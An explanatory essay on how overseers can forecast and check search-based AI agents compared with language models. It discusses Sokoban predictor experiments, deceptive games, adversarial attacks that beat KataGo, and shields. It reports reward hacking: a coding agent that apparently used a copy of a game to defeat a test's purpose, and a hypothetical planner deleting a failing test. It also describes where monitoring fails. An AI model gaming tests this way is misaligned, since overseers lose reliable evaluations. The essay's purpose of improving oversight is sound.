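A chain of thought can include a reason for an action, though that reason may not be what caused it. A search record contains the numbers that caused the action but no reason for it. In the maze with wet paint on the floor, for example, the search program's log cannot include the paint because the program's simulator leaves it out. A language model that has read a warning about the paint can write that it will take another route, even though nobody programmed it to consider paint.

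An overseer who has the search program's code can establish that the paint had no effect on its choice, because nothing in the calculation represents paint. If a language model's reasoning leaves out the paint, the overseer learns much less, because the paint may still have affected the choice. The patient's sex, for example, affected diagnoses even when the reasoning never presented it as a factor.

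An overseer can test either kind of agent by removing a detail and running the decision again. For a search program with a fixed number of simulations and a recorded random seed, one rerun shows whether the move changes. Bürger and colleagues needed thousands of chains of thought per case, and still learned only how often a detail mattered on average.

Written reasoning has a clear advantage when an agent misunderstands an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's analysts could see from Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning that it wrongly believed a click had teleported its character, which explained why it failed on the next level. An overseer couldn't find such a mistaken belief in a search's visit counts. They could find it in a simulator written as code, but probably not in a learned one like MuZero's.

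A search record should remain more reliable than written reasoning under a penalty like Google's. Suppose a developer penalized AlphaZero's network during training whenever a forbidden move received the most visits. If the program always plays the most visited move, the network can avoid the penalty only by leading the search to a different move. The penalty would not prevent harms that the developer had not thought to forbid, and it would still be as hard as before to tell how the network arrives at its value estimates.

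## Can a search agent's next moves be predicted?

A record of how an agent decided can help an overseer prevent harm only if it helps the overseer forecast what the agent will do next. In the maze from the first section, an overseer could forecast the agent's next action (east) or its next several actions (east twice, north four times, west twice). The overseer could also forecast an event, such as whether the agent will enter the bottom right corner within five moves, or the final outcome, which is whether it reaches the exit. An overseer may be good at one of these forecasts and bad at another.

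### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Someone watching a strong chess program play a beginner can be almost certain that the program will win but have little idea of its next move. As a program gets stronger, observers become more confident that it will win but less able to predict how. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue to explain why such a program's moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play them and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue, so a weaker player cannot always predict them.

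Chess ratings make the outcome forecast precise. If one player's Elo rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a draw counts as half a point. A gap of 100 points predicts a 64% share, as *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) notes, and a gap of 400 predicts 91%. The formula needs no information about how either side plays.

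Individual moves are much harder to forecast. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines about 6,000 positions from human games in which at least ten moves were rated within a quarter of a pawn of the best one. The players chose the top-rated move in 17.76% of these positions and a move outside the top ten in 24.49%.

Arbital's claim covers only predictions made without a machine. An overseer with a copy of the program can predict its next move by running the copy from the same position with the same settings, provided the search finishes before the real program acts.

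The outcome of an unseen game is also harder to forecast, because ratings depend on past results and a new game has none. Even YOLOBOT won only about half of its games, and monitors that predicted wins from search statistics did little better than a one-line rule. A program that is winning may also enter a search trap without any sign of it in its own value estimates.

### Five actions ahead in Sokoban

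Chung and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether search makes an agent easier to predict. They trained four kinds of agent for 25 million moves each on Sokoban levels with four boxes and four targets. They then trained a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do. One version of the predictor received only the current board and the action the agent had just chosen, while the other also received part of the agent's internal computation.

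| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the second predictor also received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned model, with 100 simulations per move | The most visited line of simulated play |
| Thinker | Has learned for itself how to plan in a learned model | All its simulated lines and a summary of its search tree |
| DRC | A network that seems to plan internally | The network's internal numbers at every computing step |
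| IMPALA | A network that shows no sign of planning | The numbers in one of the network's later layers |

A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right. Trained on 50,000 of MuZero's moves, the predictor was right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% with it. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy per action would be 83% without the plan and 97% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

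The internal numbers of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether these numbers contained plans or were just a description of the board that was easier to learn from. The second explanation seems more likely for IMPALA, which does not appear to plan.

DRC plans, but its plans are hard to turn into a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict its action at each of the next ten steps, but the probes did only slightly better than their baseline. DRC represents routes across the board instead of a sequence of actions, and an observer usually cannot tell which planned route the agent will follow next.

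Chung and colleagues also tested event prediction. They painted a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Seeing the agent's plans made the predictor much more accurate for MuZero and Thinker. Seeing the internal numbers of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because training did not reward those networks for tracking the colour.

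### Running a copy instead of reading a plan

The other half of the experiment is less favourable to search. Chung and colleagues trained a simulator of Sokoban alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the predictor the result. Its forecasts of both actions and events were better for these two agents than for MuZero and Thinker with their plans. The simulator was so accurate that the agents behaved almost exactly the same in it as in the real game.

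An overseer with an accurate simulator and a copy of the agent can predict its moves by running the copy in the simulator, even if the agent has no readable plan. Chung and colleagues did not run MuZero or Thinker this way. To forecast five steps of an agent that plans five steps ahead, the simulator would have to stay accurate for ten steps, because the agent also plans from the last simulated position. Their comparison is therefore between forecasting methods as well as agents, and it does not show that DRC is inherently easier to predict than MuZero.

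Chung and colleagues then made the simulators worse by using a much smaller network, replacing 25% of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the player up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts based on a planning agent's plan generally lost less accuracy than those based on a simulated run of DRC or IMPALA. A planner can still choose sensible moves if its model gets the values roughly right but the picture wrong. An agent placed in a faulty simulation may encounter boards unlike any it saw in training and behave in ways it never would in the real game.

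For events, neither method was consistently more robust. The small simulator sometimes left out the blue square, so even a correct list of the agent's moves could not show whether the agent would stand on it. These results are also less certain than the main ones, because the researchers trained only one agent of each kind for each type of fault, compared with three in the original setting.

The experiment used a modified version of MuZero. DeepMind's original version plans with lists of learned numbers that need not resemble the game. Chung and colleagues instead used the model from Thinker, which predicts the visible board, and added a training penalty for any difference between the predicted picture and the real one. They wanted the model to keep track of everything on the board, including things that earn no reward, such as the blue square.

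An unmodified MuZero would still record which actions it simulated, so its plans might predict actions almost as well. Event forecasts would probably lose more accuracy, since they depend on where things are on the board. Chung and colleagues didn't test this. They found that the added penalty didn't make MuZero play worse, and that it played Sokoban better with the new model than with its original one. At least in this game, a developer could make a planner's predictions readable with little loss in performance.

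It is unknown how far the result extends beyond Sokoban. Chung and colleagues list testing only one environment and a few algorithms as limitations, and there seems to be no published replication in another game. The test levels were new to the predictors but followed the same rules as the training levels. In an unseen game, an overseer would not have 50,000 examples of the agent's earlier moves and would have to rely on the plan alone or on a predictor trained elsewhere.

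### One junction, two rewards

A search agent's behaviour can change even when its goal does not. For example, an agent stands at a junction, with a reward of 1 two moves to the left and a reward of 10 eight moves to the right. The game ends when the agent collects either reward. The agent tries every sequence of actions up to a certain depth and chooses the one with the highest reward.

| Search depth | Best reward found on the left | Best reward found on the right | Choice |
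|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 to 7 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 8 or more | 1 | 10 | Right |

If the agent has four actions at each step, a complete search takes 20 simulated steps to depth two, 21,844 to depth seven and 87,380 to depth eight. An overseer could therefore test the agent with a budget of 20 steps, raise the budget a thousandfold, test it again and see it go left every time. At some budget between 21,844 and 87,380 steps, the search finds the reward of 10 and the agent goes right.

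An overseer could have predicted this change from the evaluation function and the map, but not by extrapolating from the agent's past behaviour. A safety test may miss such a change if developers run it with a small search budget and then deploy the agent with a larger one.

The same junction shows why replanning can make a forecast wrong. Suppose the agent first searches to depth eight and logs a plan of eight moves to the right. After one move, the large reward is seven moves away and the small one is three. If another program then slows the computer so that the search reaches only depth six, the agent finds only the small reward and turns round. The log of the first decision was complete and accurate, but the agent never made the second move in the plan.

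An agent that replans also reacts to what it observes, and in a game of chance nobody can know those observations in advance. If a monster steps into the agent's path, its designers want it to make a new plan. An overseer can replace the old forecast with the new plan after every step, so the next action is always the easiest to forecast. But an overseer who waits for the search to finish before forecasting that action may have only milliseconds to step in.

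YOLOBOT stops replanning once it finds a complete solution in a game without chance. An overseer who has that solution can predict the rest of the game, provided YOLOBOT correctly classified the game as deterministic.

### Random simulations and unequal computers

Many search programs sample action sequences at random instead of trying them all. Suppose the agent at the junction tests random sequences of eight actions, and only one of the 65,536 possible sequences leads to the reward of 10. A search of 1,000 sequences would find it about 1.5% of the time, and a search of 45,000 about half the time. With 45,000 sequences, the agent would therefore go left in roughly half of its runs and right in the others, with only the random numbers differing between runs.

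An overseer can remove this variation by fixing the random seed and the number of simulations in advance. A copy of the program with the same settings should then make the same choice in the same position. If the search is instead limited by time, as in the video game contest, a copy on a faster machine runs more simulations and may choose differently.

The speed of the game's own code can also affect which move the agent picks. In *move selection in Alpha-Beta search*, a discussion of the general game system Ludii, Franz and DennisSoemers (2023) consider two descriptions of the same game that run at different speeds. Within the same time limit, the search reaches different depths in the two versions and may therefore pick different moves. It may also choose at random between moves of equal value.

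Splitting a search between processor threads can make it unrepeatable even without deliberate randomness. In *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, the user stavros describes playing the first seven moves of a game many times against the chess engine Stockfish on an old phone. With one thread, the engine gave the same replies and evaluations every time. With two threads, the evaluations differed, and sometimes the moves did too. Another member explained that the threads run for slightly different times each time. This was one user's informal test, but the cause applies to any search whose threads share results, because they exchange those results in a different order when their timing changes.

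Chess programs give some idea of how often more search changes a real decision. Heinz (1999) used the program DarkThought to repeat an experiment by Hyatt and Newborn. At depths of 11 to 14 half-moves, searching one half-move deeper still changed the preferred move in about 16% of searches on average. Between 30% and 50% of the new choices were moves that the program had not ranked first at any shallower depth, so an overseer would not have found them in a complete list of its earlier first choices.

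Some of these changes matter little. In *Experimental Results*, another part of the same study, DarkThought searched 343 positions to a depth of 14 half-moves and recorded when a move it had ranked first earlier returned to first place. When this happens, several good moves typically have almost equal values and alternate in first place. The exact move is then hard to predict, but the choice may not affect who wins. The rates come from 1990s chess programs and may not hold for today's engines or for other games.

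### Repeated runs of language models

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. An unusual token early in its reasoning can change everything it writes afterwards, and therefore the action it takes. In a tree search, random numbers affect individual simulations, and averaging over many simulations reduces their influence unless the decision depends on one rare discovery, as it does at the junction.

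Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much 15 language models varied when they repeated the same tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, either as a general assistant or in simulated customer service. If a model succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models tended to use the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. An overseer could therefore more easily predict that an agent would search the web and open a file than predict which it would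 do first.

Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. The reasoning models did not offer this setting. Some variation remains even at zero because a server may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests, which changes the rounding. As with Stockfish on two threads, this variation comes from hardware timing. An overseer who runs the model on their own computer may be able to control it, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot.

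Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, have the same problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that completes a task once may fail at the same task the next time. They attribute this partly to ambiguous instructions, which an agent may interpret differently on each run.

### Forecasting a language model's actions

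*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of the Sokoban experiment for a language model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through grid mazes one action at a time. They then trained small networks to predict the model's next ten actions from its internal activations. The best network correctly predicted the next action 66.49% of the time and all of the next five 7.3% of the time. Random guesses among four directions would be right 25% and 0.1% of the time.

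These figures are far below MuZero's 87%, but the tests were not equally hard. Arghal and colleagues' predictor received only numbers from inside the model at three tokens, not the maze itself, and it had 3,000 training runs. They kept it simple so that it could not solve the maze on its own. They were measuring how much of a plan those numbers contained, whereas Chung and colleagues wanted the best forecast they could get.

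The model's reasoning made its immediate action easier to predict but not its later ones. The network correctly predicted the next action 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.49% of the time afterwards. For sequences of five or more actions, the network predicted better using the numbers from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the maze as a whole to the next step.

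A model's choice of tool is much easier to predict than the details of how the model will use it. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed up agents by starting a tool before the model had finished reasoning. As soon as Qwen3-32B produced its first token, they copied its state and forced the copy to name a tool immediately. Across five benchmarks, the copy named the right tool between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time.

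On one of these benchmarks, a set of research questions called GAIA, the copy predicted the tool's exact inputs correctly 7.6% of the time at the start of the chain of thought, 61.0% after 80% of it, and 97.5% at its end. An overseer could know early that the model was about to search the web, but often could not know what it would search for until shortly before the search. The copy's confidence was some guide to whether it had predicted the right tool, averaging 0.90 when it had and 0.46 when it had not.

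Forecasting more than one action ahead is also harder because the agent has not yet seen the results of its next steps. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to forecast their own actions to improve their task performance. Forecasting two actions beyond the current one helped most. Performance was slightly lower with four, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the growing influence of observations that the forecast cannot include.

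A written chain of thought can help with forecasts even where its plain meaning does not. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a network to read one run of a model's reasoning and estimate how likely the model was to give the same answer again. They obtained the correct likelihoods by running the model ten times on each question. The network was more accurate than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute. It worked best when it started as a copy of the model it was forecasting, but an outside overseer of a commercial model could not make such a copy.

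Asking the model to explain itself afterwards was less useful. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five other models tried to forecast how a model would behave if its input changed, with or without that model's explanation. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the forecasts. Further training made the explanations more specific but often wrong, so they helped the weaker forecasters and misled the stronger ones.

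A language model's written plan is also a weaker basis for forecasts than MuZero's search. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which language models tried to fix software bugs, most of them with instructions to follow a stated plan. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it, repair it and test the repair. GPT-5 mini usually didn't reproduce the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 left out parts of the plan or changed their order more often than the other three models. The models followed the plan more closely when it was repeated every five steps. The software around these agents did not enforce the plan, and the models could choose each action without consulting it. MuZero's plan comes from the same search that selects its move, so it normally takes the first action in the plan.

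## What happens when a search agent's goal or model is wrong?

An overseer who can forecast a search agent's moves still has to check whether the agent is searching for the right thing. The goal may leave something out, the evaluation function may overrate some states, or the forward model may be inaccurate. In the maze from the first section, each fault can send the agent north, up the short passage, but more search corrects only the fault in the evaluation function.

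Suppose the square at the top of that passage is a flowerbed instead of a wall, and the goal is to reach the exit in as few moves as possible. Going north through the flowers takes four moves and going east takes eight. North is the right choice under that goal, which has no penalty for trampling flowers, and searching further won't change that. In a larger garden, more search could cause the harm. A program that looks five moves ahead would miss a shortcut through flowers ten moves away, but one that looks fifteen moves ahead would take it.

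In the original example, the square is a wall that the evaluation function ignores, and a longer search corrects the mistake. Suppose instead that the wall is missing from the simulator. The search finds a four-move route through it, and a longer search finds the same route because every simulated step uses the same faulty map. The agent walks two squares, hits the wall and searches again, and it will keep repeating the same plan unless something corrects the simulator. If the simulator had contained an extra wall on some route, the agent would have avoided that route. A search agent therefore tends to act on the errors that make a plan look better than it is.

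### Why the highest estimate is too high

The same effect occurs when the errors are random. Suppose a program compares moves that are all worth 50 points, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of ten points. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate averages 65 points with ten moves to compare, 75 with 100 moves and 82 with 1,000. The program plays the move with the highest estimate, so with 1,000 moves it overestimates the value of its chosen move by about 32 points on average.

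Real options differ in value, so the true values in the next table also vary around 50, with a standard deviation of ten. In the last column, one option in 1,000 is a trap that is worth nothing but always gets an estimate of 150. All figures are averages.

| Options compared | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen option | True value of the choice if there are traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
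| 10 | 72 | 61 | 60 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 0 |

With random errors alone, comparing more options still leads to better choices, although the gap between the estimate and the truth grows from 11 points to 27. With traps, comparing more options helps at first and then ruins the result. A set of 1,000 options contains at least one trap 63% of the time, and the program always chooses a trap when there is one.

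More search can also reduce random error by simulating the same option more times. If each simulation is off by ten points, the average of 100 independent ones is off by about one. MCTS benefits from this, but averaging doesn't help with a trap that scores 150 every time. Lucky values should affect OLETS more than plain MCTS because OLETS gives extra weight to the best continuation it has found. In the noise experiment described earlier, a noisy simulator reduced OLETS's wins but not those of the sample MCTS program, although the programs also differ in other ways.

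Pérez-Liébana and colleagues also distorted the values directly. They reduced the simulated score by 10% for each step into the future, so a point ten steps away counted as only 0.35. YBCRIBER's win rate fell from 89% to 56%, while the sample MCTS program's rose from 82% to 87%. When they instead subtracted a point for every action, most programs won about as often as before, but Return42's win rate fell from 82% to 71%. The same change in values can therefore affect search programs very differently.

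The noise experiment is weaker evidence about forward-model errors that a search can exploit, because random slips affect every plan. MuZero is more relevant evidence, because its search of the learned model mostly failed without the learned priors. Those priors may normally keep the search near moves that the model predicts well.

### Games built to mislead

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) tested 36 search programs on arcade games with misleading rewards, where pursuing the obvious points leads away from the best result. They used the General Video Game AI software, and every program had an accurate simulator. An exhaustive search would play all these games perfectly, so the traps work only on programs that simplify the problem to save time. They designed each trap around one such simplification.

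A greed trap offers a small reward that rules out a larger one later. In *DeceptiCoins*, the player chooses between a path with coins near its start and a path with more coins further along, and a wall then closes behind the player. *SisterSaviour* has three hostages and a scorpion that the player cannot yet defeat. Killing a hostage earns two points, and rescuing one earns a single point. *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports that a player who rescues all three can then kill the scorpion for another 17 points, for a total of 20. A player who kills all three hostages gets six points and loses.

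In a smoothness trap, a good result lies among bad ones. In the game *DeceptiZelda*, a safe route leads to an exit worth one point, and a corridor of deadly spiders leads to an exit worth ten. Most simulations that enter the corridor end in death, so its average value is low even though a careful player can get through.

A generality trap penalizes an agent for following a rule that has worked so far. In *WaferThinMints*, each of the first nine mints earns a point, and the tenth kills the player.

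Each program played each level ten times. The table shows how often the programs avoided the trap in some of the levels.

| Level | Trap | Successful plays out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| *DeceptiCoins*, level 1 | Greed | 116 |
| *SisterSaviour* | Greed | 14 |
| *DeceptiZelda*, level 1 | Smoothness | 4 |
| *DeceptiZelda*, level 2 | Smoothness | 13 |
| *WaferThinMints*, no exit | Generality | 235 |
| *WaferThinMints*, with an exit | Generality and greed | 48 |

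A program's structure predicted some of these results. A tree search can simulate the tenth mint and see that it is deadly, and most programs avoided it. Three programs, bladerunner, AtheneAI and SJA86, succeeded only once in a combined 30 plays. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these programs form general rules about objects. This explanation is less convincing for SJA86, because in the thesis, which reports 20 plays per program, SJA86 succeeded eight times while bladerunner never did.

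In other games, a program's structure was a poor guide to how well it did. A program called Greedy Search chose the better path in the first level of *DeceptiCoins* in all 20 plays, while OLETS chose the worse one in all 20. The two best programs in *SisterSaviour* both used tree search and succeeded in 12 and 9 of their 20 plays, but several other tree searches never succeeded. The results for *Invest*, a game about spending points to earn more later, are hard to use because the 2018 paper's first table lists ten successes in ten plays for bladerunner and its second lists none in 20.

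Anderson and colleagues argue that sophisticated programs are easier to deceive because they rely on more assumptions. The rankings support this only weakly. YOLOBOT, the most successful program in the official contest, came fourth. IceLab, which had never placed above tenth in that contest, came first. But simple methods took most of the bottom places, and depth-first search failed in all 110 of its plays.

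Some of the failures also depend on what the researchers counted as success. When they added an exit to *WaferThinMints*, the number of programs that reached the full score fell from 26 to 8, because most left early. Many programs' evaluation functions rate a win far above any ordinary score, so leaving early achieved the outcome they rated highest, but not the one the researchers wanted.

More training can make a similar mistake worse. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) reports tests of a neural network that learned some of these games without a simulator. In one game, a flower grows in value from zero to ten points until the player picks it. Anderson explains that the network's score rose at first, then fell as the network learned to reach the flower faster and picked each new one before it had grown. In *Invest*, the network learned to make an investment and then walk to a corner, probably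 because it happened to be standing there when an earlier investment paid out.

Anderson also built programs that run several search methods at every step and combine their outputs. These programs had the three highest win rates on the deceptive games, but they won less often in some ordinary games. Combining methods with different weaknesses may therefore make a program harder to mislead than using a single method.

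### Beating a superhuman Go program

The programs tested on the deceptive games win only about half of their ordinary games. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines MCTS with a network trained on games against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see its weights, and it had to follow the normal rules of Go. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early when playing without search. The researchers stopped this with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

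They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, many times more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. When Wang and colleagues raised this to a million simulations per move, the attacker won 82% of 50 games. At ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72% of another 50. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% may be due to chance.

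Through most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%. Often it fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Until then, an overseer reading the search record would have seen high confidence and no warning. The search was working as designed, but the network's evaluation of the ring was wrong, and even very large searches often failed to reveal the mistake in time.

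The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Ratings like those in the previous section use a player's results against some opponents to predict its results against others, so they would have made KataGo an overwhelming favourite. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had many users, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of this weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's game records. He then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo program on a public server.

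### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but the researchers could still train new ones. The second was to alternate nine times between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was to build a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, to see whether KataGo's network type caused the weakness.

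All three defences failed against new attackers. The table gives the attackers' win rates and, in brackets, the number of simulations KataGo or the transformer program ran per move. It combines results from both studies with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
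|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Retrained | – | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | – | 42% (65,536) |
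| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker trained separately | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | – | 78% (65,536) |

Extra search helped in every test that varied it, but by very different amounts. It almost eliminated one attack, but the others in the table still won between 17.5% and 72% of their games against KataGo, even when it searched far more than it needs to for superhuman play. The defences also increased the computing needed to find an attack. For example, the final attacker from the nine rounds took about a quarter as much computing as the program it beat.

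Most of the successful attacks used some form of ring. Humans find the variations similar and easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one did not reliably protect it from the next. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the attacker uses them to revive a dead group. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move.

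Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because very different networks share it. A program that only plays itself may never see the positions an unusual opponent would create. One alternative is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such an experiment with the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Two methods of this kind produced players that were harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. Those players were trained networks, so the experiment does not show how the same training would work with a tree search.

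Since these tests, KataGo has begun using transformer networks for self-play. According to its training site, the switch came in August 2026 and the new networks are stronger than the earlier ones. Their greater strength does not show that the weakness is gone. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker, although the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper network might do better.

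These results mean that an overseer can treat a program's long record of wins as good evidence only about the kinds of position in that record. An opponent can deliberately steer the program into other kinds of position. The program may also reach them on its own if its search finds a state that its network overrates.

### What a search cannot do

Even when KataGo lost to these attacks, it only placed stones or passed. A search program can choose only from the actions in its forward model. A player in the video game contest has a few keys, so it cannot change its score by editing a file, however long it searches. When a badly chosen weight made Cluneplayer give away pieces, the mistake affected only the game.

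A language model with tools has far more options, because it can usually run any command its computer accepts, including ones its developers never considered. Its reward hacking can therefore happen outside the intended task. One example is the coding agent in Rodionov's 2026 study that apparently used a second copy of the game as its simulator. That would have been normal play in the video game contest's planning track, but ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test learning from few real actions, so the same behaviour defeated the test's purpose. The graph explorer from the 2025 preview could not have done this, because its only actions were the game's own keys and clicks.

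Language models can also take shortcuts within the solutions they submit, as in Google's training run with the accidental penalty. A search agent with an incomplete goal behaves much the same way, since both find whatever earns the reward, but the two differ in how many ways of earning it are available to them.

A program with few available actions can still do a lot of harm. One that controls a dam may only be able to open and close a gate, but it could still flood a town that its simulator leaves out. An overseer may therefore know every action the program can take without knowing everything those actions will cause.

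The limit also becomes weaker when the agent builds its own model. MuZero learns to predict rewards and values, so its search can find rewards that exist only in the learned model, but its developers still choose the list of actions. An agent that writes its own simulator, as GPT-6 Astra did, can also choose which actions to include. Suppose a coding agent writes a planner to make a failing test pass. Repairing the program takes ten steps and works 60% of the time, while deleting the test takes one step and always works. If the agent includes both as possible actions and the goal is only that no test fails, the planner will choose deletion. Even a very small search budget would be enough to find that plan, because it is only one step long.

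In that case, the search no longer confines the agent, and only its permissions and sandbox can still limit what it does. Astra could write new programs at any time, so an overseer could not have relied on any one program's action list to confine it.

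## What would overseers have to do differently?

People who oversee language models mostly read what a model writes and watch what it does. With a search agent, they could also inspect the parts that produce its decisions, in many cases before it acts. The table lists seven places to check.

| Part | What to check | Who could check it | Main cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Whether it counts harm as well as success | People who know where the agent will work | Expert time | Harms nobody thought of |
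| Forward model | Its predictions against real results | The developer, or a tester with access to the agent | Many trial actions | Rare events and untried situations |
| Evaluation function | Its terms if it is code, its values in odd positions if it is a network | The developer, or outsiders who can query it | Computing time to look for weaknesses | Weaknesses nobody found |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do in each situation | The operator | Loss of useful actions | Harmful side effects of permitted actions |
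| Search budget | Simulations per decision | The operator, or the owner of the computers | Worse decisions | Harmful plans that are easy to find |
| Proposed plan | Where it leads | A human reviewer or a monitoring program | Delay | Later changes of plan |
| Log | Whether it is complete and leads to the move the agent made | An auditor with a copy of the agent | Storage and reruns | Anything the simulator leaves out |

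### Goals, models and budgets

Someone who knows the setting may be better than the programmer at checking a goal. In the maze with the flowerbed, a gardener would notice at once that nothing penalises trampling the flowers. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an unseen game, so this check is weakest in unseen games, which is also where the agent is most useful.

Overseers can easily check the forward model while the agent is running, because software can compare each predicted state with the state that follows. In a conversation with James Manyika, Yann LeCun compares this to experimental science, where a scientist predicts a result, runs the experiment and corrects the theory if the two differ (2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). But this check finds an error only after the agent has acted. If the agent opens a dam after failing to predict a flood, the correction comes too late to prevent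 it. Overseers therefore need tests beforehand for actions that could cause irreversible harm.

Overseers need to test a network's evaluations differently, for example by training an attacker like the ones that beat KataGo. This takes a lot of computation, and if the attacker fails, the overseer learns only that weaknesses are hard to find.

The operator should set the search budget in simulations instead of seconds, so that a copy of the agent can repeat its decisions. The developer should test the agent with the budget it will have when deployed. But a limit on each decision can understate the search behind it. MaastCTS2 keeps part of its search tree from one move to the next, so its later decisions also use simulations from earlier moves.

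Existing rules on computing power would not impose such a limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in European, American and British policy all concern the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but sets no threshold for computing during use. Ansari rates 20 ways to govern computing during use and finds that commercial providers already run the technology behind 15 of them. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the system itself and wanted to evade the rules. The ratings also assume a large commercial provider, whereas a program like OLETS can run on one ordinary computer that no provider meters.

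### Blocking actions with a shield

The same action may be safe in one place and dangerous in another, so an operator cannot always make an agent safe by deleting dangerous actions from a list. A shield is a program that blocks an action only in situations where it could lead to breaking a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested shields on agents that learn by trial and error. In one test, a robot on a 9 by 9 grid had to visit coloured areas in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row.

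To build a shield, the developer supplies the rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings respond to each action. Software treats these as a game between the agent and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the surroundings could force the agent to break the rule. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to one of those states.

A corridor example shows why the shield has to look ahead. The robot starts at S and its goal is X. Each B is a bomb, and the robot may be on a bomb for at most two steps in a row.

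```
S . B B B . X
```

The shield lets the robot step onto the first bomb because the robot can still step back. Moving to the second bomb would break no rule, since it would be only the robot's second step in a row on a bomb. But from there, the robot would spend a third step on a bomb whether it went forwards, went back or stood still, so the shield blocks the move from the first bomb to the second. If the corridor had only two bombs, the shield would let the robot cross.

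Now suppose the corridor has three bombs but the shield's model contains only the first two. The shield lets the robot onto the second bomb because the model shows clear floor beyond it. The robot's next step then breaks the rule, even though the shield's calculation was correct for its model. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of the danger, and argue that no method can avoid this when the safe actions depend on the situation.

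The shield guarantees safety only in a world that fits its model of the environment. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the software therefore counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. An overseer could instead use that event as an alarm and stop the agent.

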